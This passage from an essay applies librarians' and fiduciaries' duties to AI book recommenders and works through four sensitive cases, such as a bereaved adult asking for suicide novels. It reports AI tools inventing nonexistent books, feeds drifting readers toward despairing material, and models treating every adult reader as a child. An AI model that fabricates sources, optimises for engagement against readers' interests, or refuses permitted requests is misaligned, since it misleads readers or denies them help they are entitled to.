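3. Therefore, an AI recommender has an advisor's duties.

Nobody can reprimand software, so the duties fall on whoever controls it. Several organisations may share control, such as the company that trained the model, the firm that built the app and the library that licensed it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, holds that organisations sharing control also share the duties.

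### If the advisor moved to a bookshop

One way to test the second premise is to imagine an experienced advisor leaving the library for a job in a private bookshop. Only some of the advisor's duties would carry over to the new job.

| Duty | Would the advisor still owe it in the shop? |
|---|---|
| Find out what the reader wants, without disparaging their taste | Yes |
| Describe books honestly | Yes |
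| Know the books, or admit to not knowing them | Yes |
| Keep the reader's confidences | Yes |
| Respond if the reader seems to be in danger | Yes, as anyone should |
| Put the reader's interest first | Partly, since everyone knows the shop wants to sell books |
| Offer books from all points of view | No |
| Serve children on the same terms as adults | No |

A shop can sell only crime fiction without wronging anyone, but a public library that stocked only crime fiction would fail people who had paid for it through their taxes and might have nowhere else to get books. The second premise is therefore true of duties that concern one reader and one conversation, but not of those that concern the collection as a whole.

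A librarian's duties over the collection could still come to apply to AI recommenders if most people found books through two or three assistants. Those assistants would then be in much the same position as the only library in town. They aren't yet, since 3% of Canadian book buyers discovered their purchase through an AI tool. The ranking on a very large online bookshop may come close to that position, though.

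### The norms of a role

AI researchers often describe alignment as matching a person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this description for assistants that help someone over a long period, partly because preferences change. For example, when a reader's feed has replaced poetry with crime fiction, the reader's preferences don't determine whether the recommender should serve the old ones or the new ones.

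Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with the norms of the role it fills. They point out that developers already do something like this. A company that pays people to compare two answers usually asks which better meets a standard for a good assistant, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and rarely asks which one they would personally enjoy.

A librarian's duties suggest that a good assistant wouldn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the choice to them. It respects the person's values, which can matter more than the immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and might refuse to help someone hurt them.

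Most of this would be familiar to librarians who advise readers. The exception is that a reader's values can take priority over their request, which pure preference satisfaction rules out. This improves on the librarians' standard for the readers who sought out books to make their eating disorders worse, because it gives the assistant a reason to consider more than what they asked for. But it also gives the assistant an excuse to override a request whenever it thinks it knows a reader's values better than the reader does.

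*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) raises a problem for the whole approach: nobody has agreed what an AI assistant's role is. It gives the example of someone worried about climate change who asks whether their own death would significantly cut carbon emissions. A professor in an ethics seminar could treat this as a question about individual responsibility. A friend would wonder why the person was asking, and a therapist might decline to answer. People treat the same chatbot as all three, sometimes within one conversation, and it has fewer cues than a person would about which role they have in mind.

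The role of a tool inside a library app is clear from its setting, but a general chatbot may have to infer its role provisionally from the request. If someone asks for a novel, the chatbot should act as an advisor until the person says something that a human advisor would also have to respond to.

Giving a model a role can change how it behaves. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), a test of role prompts on five models, reports that models told to act as a "mother" or a "principal" beat models given explicit principles, often by a wide margin on some safety benchmarks. But these are guardians' roles, and public libraries refuse to act in place of a parent. A model could score well by treating every reader as a child, which would make it a poor advisor to adults.

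A profession's norms may also be bad. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms can encode exclusion or harm, so describing them is different from endorsing them. For example, librarians once kept novels behind a rail. More recently, three-quarters of those surveyed in Britain would not have withheld a fighting manual from a person who hinted at using it against someone.

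Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake should negotiate the norms. Where people can't agree, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This helps little with contested books, since campaigners and librarians in Texas have argued for years and each side believes that reasonable people would agree with it. More usefully, they also suggest that if a system has little effect on anyone but its user, people who disagree can each have a system that follows their own norms. An adult's choice of novel usually has little effect on anyone else. *Position* (2026) proposes minimum requirements that a system must never violate, with wide room for different values beyond them. A ban on deceiving readers about what a book contains would be a reasonable requirement to include.

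### Doctors, lawyers and information fiduciaries

A separate argument for similar duties comes from law. A fiduciary is someone trusted to manage something valuable for another person's benefit, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, observed that doctors, lawyers and accountants are much like trustees of their clients' information and may not use it against them, even if they never promised not to. Balkin proposed treating many online companies as "information fiduciaries" because these companies also encourage customers to trust them with sensitive information, and customers can't monitor how the companies use it. The companies' duties could be narrower than a doctor's and would depend on the service and the kind of trust it invites.

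In *Symposium*, Khan and Pozen summarise the best-known critique, which takes Facebook as its main case. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, who often profit from what is bad for users. Facebook also doesn't offer professional judgement as a doctor does, and it doesn't need most of the data it collects to connect people. A client should understand the terms of the relationship, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it classifies their interests and traits.

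*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) answers the point about shareholders. Corporate law already requires directors to make a company meet its legal obligations to others, so a duty to users would bind them too. This is a good reply about what the law could require, but a company with strong reasons to evade a duty will probably try to.

The complaint about expertise applies less to a book recommender than to a social network, because choosing books for people is the advisor's job. The complaint about data applies just as strongly, since a shop can answer a request for sad horror novels without knowing that the reader was awake at four in the morning.

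Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that the proposal to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed because platforms lack a defined purpose and users don't really delegate anything to them. But companies market AI systems as advisors and companions, which invites the kind of trust that creates fiduciary duties. Marks cautions that "a doctor bot is not a doctor", and would look at how a company presents a system and how people actually rely on it. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants designers to adopt the fiduciary standard from the start.

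Lange's version explains why the duties would vary. They arise when a company designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and they become more demanding as people disclose more to it and use it for longer. LibraNoir needs no history of its users, so its duties may include little beyond accuracy and honesty, but they are much greater for an assistant that has discussed someone's grief with them for six months.

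Both arguments make the first premise plausible for conversational assistants, but less plausible for feeds, because people seldom ask a feed for advice. Neither argument shows that the relation between a user and an AI recommender is the same as that between a reader and a librarian, and the two relations differ in several ways that affect the duties.

### Earning money from the recommendation

A librarian earns the same whichever book a reader borrows. Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, thinks loyalty is the right ideal for companies that recommend things, but notes that almost every recommendation they make affects their income. Spotify, for example, has different licensing deals with different music companies. Banning all such conflicts would effectively ban the recommendations, and a vague disclosure in the terms of service would achieve nothing.

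Under Grimmelmann's test for search engines, a company acts wrongly when it returns results other than those it believes users will find most relevant. The test rules out passing off a publisher's paid placement as advice. It also rules out the hidden risk penalty on the painful novel, however kind the motive. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the philosophy of language to reach a similar conclusion, that someone who says only what they believe can still be dishonest if they give less information than the exchange requires.

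Lange is stricter and counts a conflict of interest as a breach even if nobody suffers. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business has done wrong even if the investment pays off. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measures. Those that track people's benefit create no conflict, and asking readers whether they were glad they read a book might be such a measure. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, so relying on them is mainly a question of competence. Measures tied to retention or revenue do create a conflict. The company must eliminate it or keep it from influencing decisions, and must stop if it can do neither.

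The last demand is too strict for an ordinary bookshop, which has to sell books. Customers know about that interest and can allow for it, but they can't do the same when a ranking favours whatever will keep them on the platform and doesn't tell them so. The profit motive therefore strengthens the duty of loyalty, which in practice means labelling paid placements and not rewarding a system for the hours people spend on it. Companies may lose little money by doing this, since time on the platforms barely changed in the largest trial of alternative rankings.

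### Invented books and famous ones

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Vice reports that two-thirds of them did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors, crediting Isabel Allende, for example, with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*. Fortune (2025) reports that the writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research without checking the results, and that King Features, which supplied the supplement, fired him. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, nobody at the Chicago paper's owner had reviewed the section, because the company did not usually review supplements it bought.

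One list can't show how often assistants invent books, and models have improved a great deal since. But even a low rate matters for a large service. If an assistant recommended ten million books a day and invented one title in 10,000, it would send a thousand readers a day looking for books that don't exist. Checking every pick against a catalogue, as LibraNoir does, takes few resources and removes nearly all of these errors, so companies have little excuse for skipping it.

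A false statement about a real book is harder to catch than an invented title and can do more damage. Someone who looks for *Tidewater Dreams*, which does not exist, wastes ten minutes. A reader who is told that a novel does not describe how a character died may rely on that, then find the description in chapter twelve. It is therefore more important for the assistant to say where its description of a real book came from.

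Fame also distorts recommendations, in a way that a catalogue check won't reveal. Suppose a system scores books by their average rating but, sensibly, distrusts averages based on few ratings. A common formula is

$$\text{score}=\frac{n\bar{r}+m\mu}{n+m}$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings, $\bar{r}$ is their average, $\mu$ is the average across all books, and $m$ sets how cautious the system is. Let $\mu$ be 3.9 and $m$ be 50. A little-known novel with ten ratings averaging 4.6 scores 4.02. A bestseller with 10,000 ratings averaging 4.3 scores 4.30 and ranks higher, although the few people who read the other novel liked it more. The little-known novel would need 66 ratings at the same average to overtake, and it will collect them slowly if the system seldom shows it.

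Recommenders can have a popularity bias, which means they favor books that are already popular. In Doting's study of Goodreads, one standard method at first drew all its recommendations from 6% of the books. Chatbots probably have a similar bias, since people write far more about famous books, and publishers write some of that text.

A librarian who suggests a bestseller to one reader does nothing wrong, but an AI recommender that suggests it to a million readers influences what publishers buy next, because editors justify new books by pointing to old ones that sold. The duty of competence is therefore broader for the company running the recommender, which has to make good individual suggestions and also check how much of the catalogue the system ever recommends.

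### The same mistake everywhere

Librarians make mistakes too, but different librarians make different ones. Suppose each has a one in 20 chance of wrongly leaving a good novel off a list. If a reader asks two librarians who judge independently, the chance that both leave it off is one in 400. If the reader asks two apps built on the same model, with the same error rate, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake, so the chance stays close to one in 20.

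The case for acting on a hunch about a reader is weaker for an AI recommender than for a librarian. A librarian who feels uneasy about someone can start with a gentler book without saying why, and a wrong guess affects one person briefly. The same guess built into a model affects everyone who resembles that person, and they can't easily get a second opinion. The guess should therefore meet a higher standard of evidence, and readers should be able to see it.

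A company with many users can also learn things that no librarian could. A librarian may never find out that a memoir distresses one borrower in ten, but a service with 50,000 readers of that memoir could ask them. Lange argues that a company that could detect slowly accumulating harm and doesn't look has already failed in its duty of care. He acknowledges that looking also gives the company more power over its users. The company could look without monitoring individuals by asking readers voluntary questions about books, though the worst affected readers may be the least likely to reply.

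### Memory, and knowing when to stop

Many AI recommenders depend on a record of past loans, which a librarian can do without when advising a reader. Keeping this record strengthens the duty of confidentiality and adds a duty to let readers correct what the system stores about them.

Correction is difficult when the memory is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model summarise each person's tastes in a short paragraph based on their past reviews. A second model used that paragraph to help predict the person's ratings. On film and hotel reviews, the method was about as accurate as established ones. People might well want to know if their profile said they preferred stories in which nobody recovers, and in principle they could read the paragraph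 and delete that sentence, though the researchers simulated such edits instead of asking real users to make them.

An advisor also stops making suggestions when the reader takes a book home, and starts again only when the reader comes back. A feed offers another item as soon as the last one finishes, and an assistant can keep a conversation going for hours. Advisors never needed a rule about when to stop suggesting things, so their codes contain no close precedent for a duty to stop. A recommender should treat a request as finished once it has answered it, and should not treat one accepted recommendation as a request for more like it.

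### Who answers for a bad recommendation

A reader with a complaint about a librarian can take it to the director or the library's board. When libraries use AI, ALA wants people to remain accountable for automated decisions and staff to have the authority to override recommendations that look arbitrary or wrong. It also says that the few companies controlling AI development have incentives that are not aligned with those of libraries or the public good.

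Library staff already find this kind of accountability hard to achieve. In *It's Like Talking to a Good Friend*, Jones and Kemp note that people can complain to Libby only after using the AI tool, and that the complaints concern the titles it suggested. They found accountability "very difficult" with the e-book service Hoopla, where responsibility passes through three or four parties. The summer reading list also went through several parties, including the newspapers that bought and printed it.

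When a library makes a mistake, someone local usually has to explain the decision in public. This kind of accountability is easy to idealise, and in Salford the librarian was the one who lost a career. But a company without it has a weaker claim to the discretion given to advisors, and a stronger duty to publish its rules and let outsiders test them. Lange wants reviewers to have the authority to publish their findings and no commercial ties to the company.

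### Four requests

Despite these differences, an AI recommender still has a librarian's duties to listen, describe books accurately, disclose what has been held back, keep confidences, put the reader ahead of revenue and respond to danger. These duties are applied to four cases below. No library or company has adopted the answers as policy, and a reasonable person could accept the duties but disagree with some of the answers.

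### A bereaved adult wants a novel about suicide

The assistant should suggest three or four unsparing novels in its first reply, and say how each one reads and which of them describe the method. If two fit equally well, it can list the one without that detail first, as long as it also names the other. It can also ask what the reader hopes the book will do.

The reader is an adult who has made a clear request, and no trial shows that such novels harm bereaved people. The best evidence for caution concerns detailed accounts of a method, so before choosing a novel, the reader most needs to know whether it contains one.

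A serious objection is that an AI recommender handles far more requests than a librarian. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask for novels about suicide is in immediate danger and gives no sign of it. A librarian who hears the request 50 times in a career will almost certainly never meet such a person, but a service that hears it ten million times will meet about a hundred. The company knows this in advance, so it can't claim ignorance as the librarian could. But refusing the request would also turn away 9,999,900 other people, many of them grieving, and nobody has shown that it would protect the hundred. With little effort, the service could reach all of them by describing the method in neutral terms and putting a support line beside every novel on the subject.

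The answer changes if the reader mentions a plan to die. The books then have to wait while the assistant responds to the danger.

### An adult recovering from an eating disorder wants a memoir of one

The assistant should be more selective with memoirs about eating disorders, looking for ones that give substantial space to recovery and leave out weights, calorie counts and techniques. It should also tell the reader that in a survey of people with eating disorders, large majorities reported both being helped and being harmed by such memoirs. If the reader wants a particular memoir, the assistant should say what it contains and not pretend that it is unavailable.

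This request differs from the bereaved reader's because people with the same illness have reported harm from this kind of book. The reader also chose to say that they are recovering, so the assistant can use that fact without inferring anything from their behaviour. On reflection, they presumably want to recover, and a memoir without numbers would support that aim while meeting their request. The service should not then fill their suggestions with diet books, as some feeds have done to people interested in body positivity.

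A clinician might object that the illness can shape the request. Some people look for these memoirs in order to get worse, and respecting their autonomy may worsen the disorder. Asking about motives won't reliably identify them, because they can lie, and this is the main reason to select memoirs by content. A memoir that describes no techniques is less useful to someone looking for them, and other readers lose little. Readers can still be hurt by comparing themselves with the author.

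If the reader asked which memoir mentions the lowest body weight or describes restricting food in the most detail, the assistant should decline to rank books that way and ask how the recovery is going. If the reader's own therapist had recommended a memoir, the assistant would have more reason to help, since the therapist knows far more about the reader than the assistant does.

### A 15-year-old wants a survivor's account of abuse

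The assistant should help this reader find one. It can start with accounts written for teenagers, describe how explicit each is, and leave adult memoirs available through an ordinary search. It should always add that anyone going through something similar can talk to a child helpline or an adult they trust. It should not ask the reader to explain the request, and the service should not alert a parent because of the request alone.

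A teenager may want a book about abuse for a school project, for a friend, or because abuse is happening at home. In the last case, an automatic alert could go to the abuser. If the recommender includes a sentence about getting help, a teenager who needs it can read it without having to disclose anything. Privacy matters after the conversation too, so the title should not appear on a home screen that the family shares.

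Most parents are not abusers, and many would be the best people to help. They could fairly object that a company they have never met is discussing abuse with their child and keeping it from them. A public library would do the same, but a parent can visit the library and talk to the staff. The objection supports telling parents, when they set up an account, that the service keeps requests like this private, and letting them set general limits. It doesn't support alerting them when a child asks about abuse, because the company can't tell which parents are safe.

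If the reader says that the abuse is happening now, the assistant's urgent task is to help them work out how to reach someone who can protect them, rather than to find a book. It should be honest that it can't protect them itself. In many places a school librarian who heard the same thing would have to report it. An assistant often has nobody to report it to, so companies have good reason to arrange a proper route to human help.

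### A reader's feed has narrowed to despair over months

A feed can narrow without anyone asking it to, through small steps that don't look alarming. Suppose despairing items start at 5% of what the reader sees, and each week the system raises the odds of showing one by half because the reader lingers on them. Their share rises to about 7% after one week, 57% after eight, and 87% after twelve.

The service should limit how much of the feed this material can fill, and apply the limit to everyone so that it doesn't have to estimate anyone's state of mind. It should also show readers a plain description of what it has been sending them and offer to reset the feed. Search should stay unchanged so that readers can still find any particular work.

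The reader did not ask for this material, and other items can easily replace it. The company's own system narrowed the selection, so the company can't claim that a limit intrudes on a free choice.

The main weakness of this answer is that no trial has shown that widening such a feed makes a despairing person feel better. Some people find comfort in bleak art, and a limit might take away the one thing that made them feel understood. These are reasons to choose a moderate limit and measure its effects, but they don't justify letting the share climb to 87% by default.

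If an adult saw the description and chose to keep the feed as it was, the service could lift the limit on sad and serious work, but not on material that romanticises suicide, and ask again after a month or two.
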